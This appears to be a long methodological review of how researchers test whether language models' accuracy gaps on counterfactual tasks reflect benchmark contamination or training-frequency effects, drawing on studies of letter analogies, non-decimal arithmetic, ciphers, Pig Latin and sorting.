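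Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 university students. The six types were extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, repairing a wrong letter and sorting. Some puzzles had further complications, such as a reversed sequence. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', and both tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

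Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles, which appear on several web pages. They printed a shuffled alphabet in the prompt, beginning "x y l k w b", and increased the step from one letter to two. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types, while 121 students were about as accurate as on the original puzzles. The students' result counts against the prediction of one of the original researchers, who had expected the changes to make the puzzles much harder for people too.

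GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which only require letters that are already in the puzzle. Hodel and West take this as evidence that it could work with the shuffled alphabet. Success at removing repeated letters doesn't support that conclusion, because the task doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet. Hodel and West also tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with a step of one letter, and it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on five of the six puzzle types, which is a low threshold for showing that it understood the task.

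Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the step at one letter and varying how many letters were out of place, from none to 20. They also made up alphabets of symbols. The average scores across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, were 75.3% for the human participants, 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when letters were moved and worse still with symbols.

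In the comprehension check, the models had to give the letter just before or after a given one. GPT-4 got at least 93% right in every kind of alphabet, so it interpreted "next letter" correctly. GPT-3.5 may have misinterpreted "previous letter", since it got only 49% of the affected cases right when two letters had swapped places.

The human scores show that a shuffled alphabet doesn't make these puzzles harder for people. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that it could still make them harder for a language model, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. That takes counting, which language models are known to do badly.

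To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It typically used code to replace letters with their positions. In one puzzle, "q a h v" changed to "q a h m", which became positions 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 identified that the last position had gone up by two and applied the same change to the other string. With code, it solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%), about as well as human participants.

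Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added further controls when they published the study under the same title. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, and the version that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. A chain of thought helped only a little. GPT-4 also struggled to judge how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. For distances from −2 to 2, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range.

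Hodel and West's puzzles were already public when this version of GPT-4 was trained, so contamination was possible. Webb and colleagues therefore made a new shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on it. Recall of the published puzzles is thus very unlikely to explain its success.

Lewis and Mitchell answered in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver can see which letter comes after "b" without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. Their comprehension check supports this, since GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter.

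But to solve a puzzle, the model has to see how the example changed and then make the same change to a new string. The test of distances is about the first step, and the comprehension check tests the second. Both results can be right if GPT-4 could find the next letter on request but often failed to notice that one letter was the next after another. Whether that counts as a failure of analogy depends partly on how analogy is defined. Noticing the relation between two letters looks like part of analogical reasoning, but a simple lookup can also do it.

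*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* also reports a drop that counting does not obviously explain. In grids of digits with one missing entry, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the blank could be anywhere instead of always in the bottom right corner. People's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine test positions.

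People's accuracy also dropped substantially when letter puzzles combined a symbol alphabet with one further complication, so a drop in a model's accuracy on those puzzles could just reflect a harder task.

Another objection to the code experiment is that replacing letters with positions turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, which is close to the default version. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. This is a good defense of the claim that GPT-4 with code can solve the puzzles, but it is not evidence against a training-frequency effect. Counting is an extra demand in the shuffled version partly because the ordinary alphabet appears so often in GPT-4's training data that the model doesn't need to count through it.

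The critics' evidence therefore shows that GPT-3 and GPT-4, working without code, could not solve these puzzles equally well in every alphabet, but the reply shows that GPT-4 could also solve puzzles unlike those it had memorized. To find out how much of the gap comes from counting, researchers would have to give the model code for both the ordinary and the shuffled alphabet and measure the gap that remains.

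Newer models can do much better on the shuffled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five of them on the puzzles from the reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% with a step of one letter and 97.3% with a step of two. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 58.7% and 29.5%. People had scored 51.5% with a step of two. But Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, which had been public since 2023, and did not test the ordinary one, so we can't tell from their scores whether contamination helped or whether any gap between the two alphabets remains.

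## Testing whether the model saw the test items

Leaked items usually raise only the score under the default rules, so the first control is to test the model on fresh items under those rules and see whether accuracy falls.

To run this test, a tester only needs to be able to query the model. Other contamination tests need more, such as the training cutoff date, scores from many other models, or the training data.

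### When there are no fresh items

Two-digit addition has only 8,100 possible sums, too few to supply test items the model hasn't seen. A corpus containing 50,000 such sums picked at random would miss only about 17 of them. Training text with more two-digit addition also contains more copies of the test items, so for this task no choice of test questions can separate contamination from a training-frequency effect.

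Longer sums can. There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and 50,000 random examples would cover 0.06% of them. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sums of three lengths, with the step-by-step phrase in the prompt:

| Digits in each number | Possible sums in base 10 | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 98.2% | 60.2% | 38.6% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
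| 3 | 810,000 | 87.1% | 56.8% | 32.2% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 81 million | 83.4% | 24.0% | 14.6% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base-10 accuracy on longer sums as a sign of memorization, reasoning that a stored answer is no harder to produce for a long sum than for a short one. But GPT-4 would need to have stored a large share of the 81 million four-digit sums, which is hard to believe. It probably worked most of them out, and if so, the same results are evidence against recall as the main cause of the gap.

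The four-digit results give a rough upper limit on the effect of recall. If GPT-4 could work out 83.4% of four-digit sums, it could presumably work out at least that share of two-digit sums, which are easier. Recall would then account for at most 15 points of its 98.2% accuracy on two-digit sums in base 10, and at least 45 points of the 60-point gap with base 9 would need another explanation. If contamination alone caused the gap, the gap should shrink as the sums become too numerous to store, but it was 60 points with two digits, 55 with three and 69 with four.

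If GPT-4 recalled short sums, its accuracy should drop sharply on longer ones. The sharpest drop was in base 16, not base 10. Longer sums are also harder, so accuracy would fall even without recall. A model that got each column of a base-9 sum right 62% of the time would score about 39% with two digits and 15% with four, close to what GPT-4 scored. The same calculation for base 16 gives 55% with four digits, but GPT-4 scored only 9.1%. Programmers often use two-digit numbers in base 16, so GPT-4 may have recalled some of those sums or had more practice with short numbers.

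The upper limit holds only if most of the four-digit sums were new to the model. A developer could have trained the model on millions of machine-generated sums, so a new study would do better to use ten-digit numbers.

The other tasks in the study vary in how likely their default items are to have leaked. The programs came from HumanEval, a benchmark published in 2021, and the chords from a public database. The melody task had 56 questions, each asking GPT-4 to name one of the first seven notes of one of eight tunes. The tunes had to be famous, so none could be newly written. But Wu and colleagues generated the furnished rooms, chess openings and SET boards at random, and GPT-4's accuracy also fell on the counterfactual versions of those tasks, so leaked items do not explain the gap in every task.

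### Fresh items that are as hard as the old ones

There are plenty of possible word problems, but the new ones have to be as hard as the old ones. GSM1k (2024) is an attempt to write such problems for GSM8K, the popular set of school math problems. It closely follows the original procedure and compares models' scores on the two sets. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) objects that this comparison included no statistical test, and that slight differences between the two sets may explain part of the apparent contamination.

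A program can generate as many new items as a tester wants, but they may be a different kind of problem from the original items. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the base-9 test, generated RandomCalculation, a set of 20,000 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning improved the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, even when the rewards were random. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

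The team considered two explanations for why random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500. The model might have memorized the problems, so that almost any further training would help it recall the answers, or it might be good enough at math to benefit even from poor training. If the second were true, random rewards should also help on problems the model had never seen. On RandomCalculation, a set of such problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance, so the team concluded that contamination explained the MATH-500 gains.

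I would expect this result to be suggestive at best, because the two sets differ in much more than freshness.

The answer to one RandomCalculation expression is 8586.00036544592. Models so rarely get such answers exactly right that the researchers replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. Training that helps with competition problems might fail on long decimal arithmetic for reasons unrelated to contamination. New competition problems in the style of MATH-500 would therefore have been a fairer comparison.

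### Items from before and after the cutoff

Instead of writing new questions, testers can use ones published after the model's cutoff, the date its training data end. If the model is less accurate on these than on earlier questions, testers often infer that the earlier ones leaked into the training data. The method needs questions with known dates, so it works for contest problems but not for sums.

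In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs. The rewriting changed the names, setting and test values but kept the algorithm that solves each problem. For example, a request to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target became a request to find two weights with a given total. On the rewritten problems, there was no longer a clear drop after the cutoff.

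The drop in accuracy from older to newer problems may have vanished because accuracy fell on the older ones, as expected from contamination if the models depended on the original wording, or because the rewriting made the newer ones easier. The researchers show the result as a trend over time, without a significance test, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Questions about math and physics preprints showed a similar contrast. On 1,643 multi-step problems that o4-mini wrote from theorems, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average for preprints posted after their training cutoffs. When the task was to fill in blanks in the preprints' abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. Those drops are small, since with 400 abstracts and five blanks in each, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points even if half the abstracts were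 old and half new. Three other models, tested on blanks from an earlier collection of preprints, dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points, which is more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the effect in OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public. They chose 40 preprints known to be in those data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source preprint ranked first in 77.5% of cases for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but in only 17.5% for the multi-step problems. Part of this difference may reflect shared wording, since the fill-in-the-blank questions repeat the abstract word for word. Still, the result shows that a model can have trained on a source without showing the usual signs in its answers to rewritten questions.

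The date comparison can also suggest contamination where there is none. Zhang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about current events from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower on events after its cutoff. With the questions reworded, the drop was 5.0 points. But a model's training data can't cover events that happened after training, so it would do worse on them even if no test question had leaked. Contest problems are safer because solving them doesn't require recent news, though they can become harder or easier over the years.

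A drop after the cutoff is therefore evidence of contamination only if the newer items are as hard as the older ones and need no knowledge from after the cutoff. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence of anything, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Using other models to correct for difficulty

If the fresh items turn out harder than the published ones, every model should find them harder. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to correct for difficulty. They run a set of about 20 reference models on both the suspect benchmark and a second, reference benchmark. They rank the scores on each, pair scores of equal rank, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the reference benchmark into the score to expect on the suspect one. The estimated effect of contamination is then

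δ = S(M) − H(R(M)),

where S(M) is the model's score on the suspect benchmark, R(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, and H is the curve. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the suspect one. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. To get a margin of error, they repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the models and the questions.

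With new questions generated by GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than expected (4.5 points at the lower end of the estimate). Llama 3 70B scored 6.6 points more than expected on ARC, a set of science questions.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method by deliberately training small models on test items. The comparison with new questions detected 98.4% of the 61 contaminated models, and the estimated effects were close to the true ones. A reference benchmark of rephrased questions was less sensitive. On GSM8K, it missed exactly the models that had trained on paraphrases or had gone through the items only once. These models also did well on the rephrased questions, so their original scores did not look inflated by comparison.

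The reference benchmark can also be too different from the one being tested. When Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA as the reference for GSM8K, the score of Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect this was due to Phi-2's training focus on reasoning rather than contamination, since GSM8K lets the model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options. Similarly, a base-9 test would be a poor reference for base 10, because a model could score unusually high in base 10 from having had more practice there.

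If all the reference models have seen the items, the curve already includes the benefit, so the method measures only what a model gained beyond the others. A positive result also need not mean that any item was in the training data, because Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance. Developers can inflate a benchmark score by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

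### Asking the model to finish the question

A model that has memorized a question should be able to continue it from its opening words. *The Riddle Riddle* measured memorization of riddles this way, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues did the same with math problems. They gave models the first part of each problem and counted how often the continuation matched the rest exactly. For example, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about powers of 2, and answered it correctly.

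The table shows the percentage of problems that two models completed exactly. LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 are newer than the other sets.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Given 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% | Given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

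The MATH-500 result is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen completed the second part of the problems word for word more than half the time, which nobody could do by guessing, but it completed none of the LiveMathBench problems this way.

The test is less reliable when testers give the model 80% of the problem. Qwen completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and Llama completed 3. Competition problems often end in stock phrases such as "Find m + n", which a model can supply without having seen the problem. Testers should give the model less of each problem and run the same test on problems it cannot have seen.

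A model's ability to complete a test question also does not show that memorized text raised its score. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen produced the correct answer 53.6% of the time, against 2.4% for Llama. Qwen may have recalled the answers, or it may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, as it could have done if given the full question. In the second case, the problems were in the training data, but this did not explain the score. To find out which happened, a tester would compare accuracy on problems the model can complete with accuracy on equally hard problems it cannot.

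A model that fails to complete a question may still have seen the item, since it may have learned it from a paraphrase or may remember the answer but not the exact wording. The completion test is also useless for "27 + 62", which has no ending long enough to recall.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test items directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HRM-Text* for a small model they had trained from scratch. They searched the training data for runs of 13 tokens that matched each test question, and measured overlap as the share of the question's tokens that fell inside such runs.

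To see whether overlap had raised the scores, they compared accuracy in four overlapping groups with the average for the whole benchmark. Only one benchmark showed a significant effect, DROP, which tests reading comprehension:

| Overlap with the training data | Questions | Accuracy | Standard errors from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1% | −2.53 |
| 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2% | +3.23 |
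| Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8% | −3.25 |
| 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5% | +4.85 |

Wang and colleagues count an effect as significant only if all four groups are more than two standard errors above or below the average. DROP met this condition with runs of 13 tokens but not with runs of 20. Even if contamination caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by only about 1.2 points, from 81.1% to 82.3%.

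Contamination may not have caused the difference. The questions that overlap with the training data could be easier for other reasons, perhaps because they concern well-known subjects. DROP also has several questions about each passage, so the matching text may be from the passage rather than from the question or its answer. If the model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, the standard errors are too small.

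A search like this can also miss real copies. The bare sum "27 + 62 = 89" is shorter than 13 tokens, so a tester would have to search for the sum itself. A paraphrase may share no run of 13 tokens with the original. Outsiders cannot run the search at all for most models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 30 language models in *Position* and found that developers reported how much the training and test data overlapped for only nine. The developers had released the training data for four of these models and published their methods and statistics for the other five.

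### What a negative result leaves open

If a model gets about 85% right on both 500 published items and 500 fresh ones, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the study would miss a true effect of 4 points more often than not. An effect that small hardly matters if the default-counterfactual gap is 60 points, but if the gap is 10 points, contamination could still explain a good part of it.

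Paraphrased copies of test items are harder to rule out, because a search for exact wording, a completion test and a comparison with rephrased questions can all miss them. Matched new items are the better control, because a model that has learned a paraphrase of a test item still has an advantage on that item but not on a new one.

But even fresh items can fail to reveal contamination if they are too similar to the training data. Suppose a test asks how many apples Tom has left, and the model has trained on thousands of versions with other names and numbers. It will do as well on a new version as on the published one. Whether this is contamination or practice depends on how similar a training item must be to a test item to count as a copy. Only experiments that add such items to the training data or remove them can measure how much they raised the score.

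A negative result also applies only to the models in the study. Once testers publish their fresh items, developers may train later models on them. Testers can avoid this by publishing the program that generates the items and using it to produce new ones for each test.

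## Testing whether accuracy follows how common the task is

Fresh items rule out recall of individual items, but training on similar items can still improve accuracy across the whole task, including on items harder than any in the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), for example, a small model trained on math problems with solutions of at most 10 steps could also solve problems that needed more steps.

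To test for a training-frequency effect, researchers compare tasks that are equally hard but not equally common:

1. Choose several variants of a task that require the same steps.
2. Estimate how often each variant appears in a corpus, ideally the model's own training data.
3. Use items with the same correct answers in every variant.
4. Check whether accuracy rises with the count across all the variants.

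The last step needs more than two variants. Base 9 is rarer than base 10, but it also has fewer digits and longer answers, and any of these differences could lower accuracy. If accuracy rises with the count across ten variants, another difference can explain the result only if it puts the variants in much the same order.

### How to count a task

Additions in base 9 are much harder to count in a searchable corpus than occurrences of "27". A search for "base 9" misses sums that don't name their base and finds pages that mention base 9 but contain no sums. Searching for the sums themselves is also unreliable. The string "15 + 3 = 20" is correct in base 8, but on a web page it is more likely to be a mistake in base 10. Counting base-16 numbers would overstate how common base-16 addition is, because many of them appear on the web as color codes and memory addresses and few are part of a sum.

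McCoy and colleagues counted the phrases that people use to introduce a task. For the letter-shifting ciphers, they searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", the usual name for a shift of 13. They checked the results by hand because "ROT2" is also the name of a gene and "rot-5" is also a code for numbers. Searching for encoded words had given too many false matches. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which appears in C4 as the initials of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

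The phrase method assumes that text in a cipher appears in proportion to how often people name the cipher. It misses a forum post written in rot-13 without a label, and it counts a history page that mentions Caesar's cipher but contains no encoded text. McCoy and colleagues therefore offer their counts only as a rough guide. The counts can support a claim that one task is a hundred times as common as another, but not a claim that it is twice as common.

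Exact searches can miscount. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used Infini-gram, which counts exact matches in a few public training corpora. A different quotation mark or line break prevents a match, so the result is a minimum for the number of copies. A failed query also returns nothing, which looks like a true zero, so testers should also search for a phrase they know is there. An exact search can also overcount a task, because a matching string may have nothing to do with it.

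### Common numbers are not common tasks

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied how arithmetic accuracy varies with how common the numbers are in the training data, rather than how common the task is. They mainly tested GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then had the model add and multiply numbers below 100. Their "performance gap" is the accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers minus the accuracy on the least common 10%. They also calculated this gap for pairs of numbers, ranked by how often the two appear close together.

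| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy, % | Gap for single numbers, points | Gap for pairs, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 80.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4 | 64.1 | 76.1 |

GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common. Even the rarest numbers in the test appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them many times.

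Recall does not seem to explain the whole effect. Razeghi and colleagues removed the items the model had most likely memorized, which they identified from high accuracy on numbers that often appear together. Accuracy on the remaining items still rose with frequency.

However, the task was always multiplication, and GPT-J had the same amount of training on it whether the question contained 23 or 24, so the result does not show that models do better at more common tasks. It is closer to an effect of input probability, and *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) classifies it that way. One could treat "multiplying by 24" as a task in its own right, with extra training from converting days to hours, but then one would need to count multiplications by 24, not occurrences of the number 24.

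Small numbers and multiples of 10 are both common and easy to multiply, so they could raise accuracy in the top group even if frequency had no effect. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder.

They also report an exception, in which GPT-J, given 16 worked examples, converted decades to years perfectly whether the number of decades was common or rare. They suggest that the model could generalize here because the task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, or that they had counted the wrong thing. Whatever the reason, accuracy can't differ between common and rare numbers when the model gets every item right.

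A better way to study word or number frequency is to match the items on other properties. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does this with a copying task, using words sorted into five frequency bands and matched for length across them. Copying does not depend on meaning, so the task stays the same when the words change. This design is good for measuring the effect of rare words, but it does not vary how common the task is.

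### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of the same task. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of these pairs. For the ciphers, Pig Latin and sorting, they estimated how common each version was from a corpus. For acronyms and the temperature formula, they relied on general knowledge of what people write.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Common, % | Rare, % | Same correct answers? |
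|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | shift of 13 | shift of 2 | 51 | 2 | Yes |
| Forming acronyms | first letters | second letters | 76 | 3 | Yes |
| Calculating a formula | × 9/5, + 32 | × 7/5, + 31 | 33 | 0 | No |
| The same formulas, matched answers | × 9/5, + 32 | × 7/5, + 31 | 44 | 0 | Yes |
| Writing Pig Latin | ending "-ay" | invented ending "-uv" | 39 | 13 | No |
| Sorting words | alphabetical | reverse alphabetical | 80 | 32 | No |

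Matching the answers did not shrink the gap between the two formulas, which was 33 points before and 44 after. With matched answers, GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the common formula and 1% on the rare one.

The ciphers allow a more detailed test because there are 25 possible shifts. McCoy and colleagues encoded the same 100 news sentences with each shift, then told the model which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. With every other shift, it scored below 3%. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with all the others.

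The three shifts that GPT-4 could decode are also the three most common in C4. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration of a cipher, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty explains this pattern poorly. If larger shifts were harder because they take more counting, accuracy with a shift of 2 would fall between the scores for 1 and 3, but it was 2%.

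Among the three common shifts, however, accuracy did not follow the counts. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while a shift of 13 is most common on forums. A model may also learn more from an explanation that works through an example letter by letter than from a post that only uses the code. Accuracy therefore differs sharply between common and rare shifts but does not rise smoothly with the count.

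### A graded test with Pig Latin

Pig Latin is a word game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". People disagree about which ending to add to words that start with a vowel, such as "in". McCoy and colleagues searched the Pile for each version of the rule and found 68 cases of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". They also included a "-say" version, for which they found no cases.

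These five versions of Pig Latin are nearly identical, differing only in the ending of some words. Even so, GPT-4 tended to be more accurate when translating English into the more common versions, with accuracy ranging from 23% on a rare one to 42% on the most common. Some of its mistakes were default-answer errors, such as writing "inay" when asked to write "in" as "inhay".

In the other direction, from Pig Latin to English, the version of Pig Latin made no significant difference to the accuracy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar endings being easier to remove than to produce. But this is also the only direction in which the correct answers are the same for every version. When the model writes Pig Latin, the rarer versions also have less probable answers, because "inhay" is a rarer string than "inay".

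McCoy and colleagues tried to correct for this with logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. They included the length and log probability of both the input and the output, using probabilities estimated by GPT-2, an older language model. The frequency of the version still had a significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in translating into Pig Latin. This is useful evidence, but GPT-2's estimates may differ from GPT-4's, so the correction is weaker than using identical answers. The counts are also small, and a few more pages could change the order of the rarest versions.

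### Sorting as a model control

Reverse alphabetical order is rare, but it may also be harder. Asking the same model to sort numbers helps separate rarity from difficulty, because both directions are common for numbers.

McCoy and colleagues counted phrases such as "in alphabetical order" in C4 and tested both models on lists of words and lists of numbers:

| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5, % | GPT-4, % |
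|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | about 95,000 | 76 | 80 |
| Reverse alphabetical | 629 | 15 | 32 |
| Ascending | 21,562 | 66 | 82 |
| Descending | 31,378 | 58 | 80 |

Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's accuracy at sorting words into the two orders differed by 48 percentage points. For numbers, descending order is about 1.5 times as common as ascending order, and accuracy differed by 2 points. If sorting backward were hard in itself, GPT-4 should also have struggled to sort numbers in descending order.

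GPT-4's two gaps differ by 46 points, with a standard error of about 8 given 100 lists in each condition. Accuracy may still differ between ascending and descending order, since the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 or even 10 points. But a difference of that size would explain only a small part of the gap for words.

The control does not rule out two other explanations. One is that a language model, like a person, may find it easy to count backward but hard to recite the alphabet backward. Testers could check this by giving the model two words and asking which comes later in alphabetical order. If it answers correctly, it can make the comparisons that reverse sorting requires.

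The other possible explanation is that alphabetical lists are more probable as text. The two sorting tasks can't be compared on the same answers, because a list in alphabetical order is never the right answer to a request for reverse order. McCoy and colleagues again used regression to adjust for the probability of the answers, and the direction of sorting still had a significant effect on accuracy for words but not for numbers.

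Counterfactual studies could use the same design. They would test one pair of tasks in which one version is rare, and a second pair that involves the same change but in which both versions are common. If only the first pair shows an accuracy gap, the change itself is unlikely to be the cause.

### Common tasks may be easier

People may use a task often because it is easy. Rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, is convenient because the same steps encode and decode text. A model has only 13 pairs of letters to learn and gets practice from text in either direction. This may have helped GPT-4 with rot-13, but not with shifts of 1 and 3, where encoding and decoding require different steps.

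The acronym task has a similar weakness. Language models read tokens, not letters, and the first letter of a word may be easier to retrieve than the second. McCoy and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so it had the information. But picking out a word's second letter without writing the first is a different task from spelling the whole word. Asking for the second letter of one word at a time would be a closer check.

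McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study. All five models did significantly better on first-letter acronyms and alphabetical order than on the rare versions. Claude 3 decoded some rare ciphers well, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the two formulas, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both. When a model fails at both versions of a task, the test provides little evidence about the effect of frequency.

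Testing only one pair of tasks can also mislead. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a chain-of-thought prompt, its decoding accuracy no longer differed significantly between shifts of 13 and 2, but it still did between shifts of 13 and 12.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate what current systems can do. A new study would probably need harder tasks to detect any effect of frequency, because a model that solves both the common and the rare version of a task shows no difference in accuracy between them.

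### Evidence from open training data

When the training data are public, researchers don't need another corpus as a stand-in, but they still have to decide what to count. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a natural task is hard to count because it can appear in many forms. To avoid this problem, they added invented tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

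One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden ranking, and the other was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing. Across training runs, the frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of training text to one every ten batches. Models did better on the test half when the task was more frequent, and larger models could learn tasks that were too rare for smaller ones to learn. The improvement with frequency is clear evidence of a training-frequency effect, because the test examples were not in the training data.

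It also shows that the same count can have different effects, because a task may be too rare for a small model to learn but common enough for a large one. With the total frequency held fixed, models learned the comparison task less well when its examples came in bunches with long gaps between them. If this holds for natural text, models could learn less from a task that appears in occasional bursts than its count suggests.

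In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of common words from those of common tasks. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a family of open models, so a model that picks the more frequent name will be wrong.

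The researchers trained small models from scratch on this text, adding different proportions of examples that compare countries. Early in training, the models favored the more common country regardless of the proportion. The proportion determined whether they later learned to compare countries. At 0.01% of the training data, they never did. At 0.1%, they started to give correct answers after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. Making all the countries about equally common weakened this early preference.

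Word frequency and task frequency therefore had different effects in the same models. The experiment is weaker as a test of practice alone, because the training examples covered the countries in the test, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have memorized the comparisons. The models also kept some preference for common names. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more common country, as expected from an output-probability effect.

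### Popular wording

Other recent work on open models measures how common the wording of a test item is. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested two OLMo and two Pythia models, all small by current standards, on eight language tasks. They scored each item by how often its seven-token sequences appear in the model's training data. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy differed by up to 20% between items with high and low scores.

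They then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually rarer. The accuracy of OLMo 7B fell by 15 to 20 points on PIQA and two other tests of reasoning and word prediction, and by 7 points on a fourth. It fell by 11 to 14 points on four grammar tests. Some synonyms may have changed the meaning, but a language model used to check a sample classified the meaning as unchanged in about 95% of cases. If that is right, changed meanings can't explain most of the larger drops.

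Recall is an unlikely explanation for the effect of popularity, because measures of memorization, such as whether a model could complete an item word for word, did not predict which answers it got right. But the effect doesn't show that practice at a task helps either. In the multiple-choice tests, the popularity score compares the correct option with the wrong one, so it partly measures how probable the answer is. The synonyms also change the question's wording but not the task.

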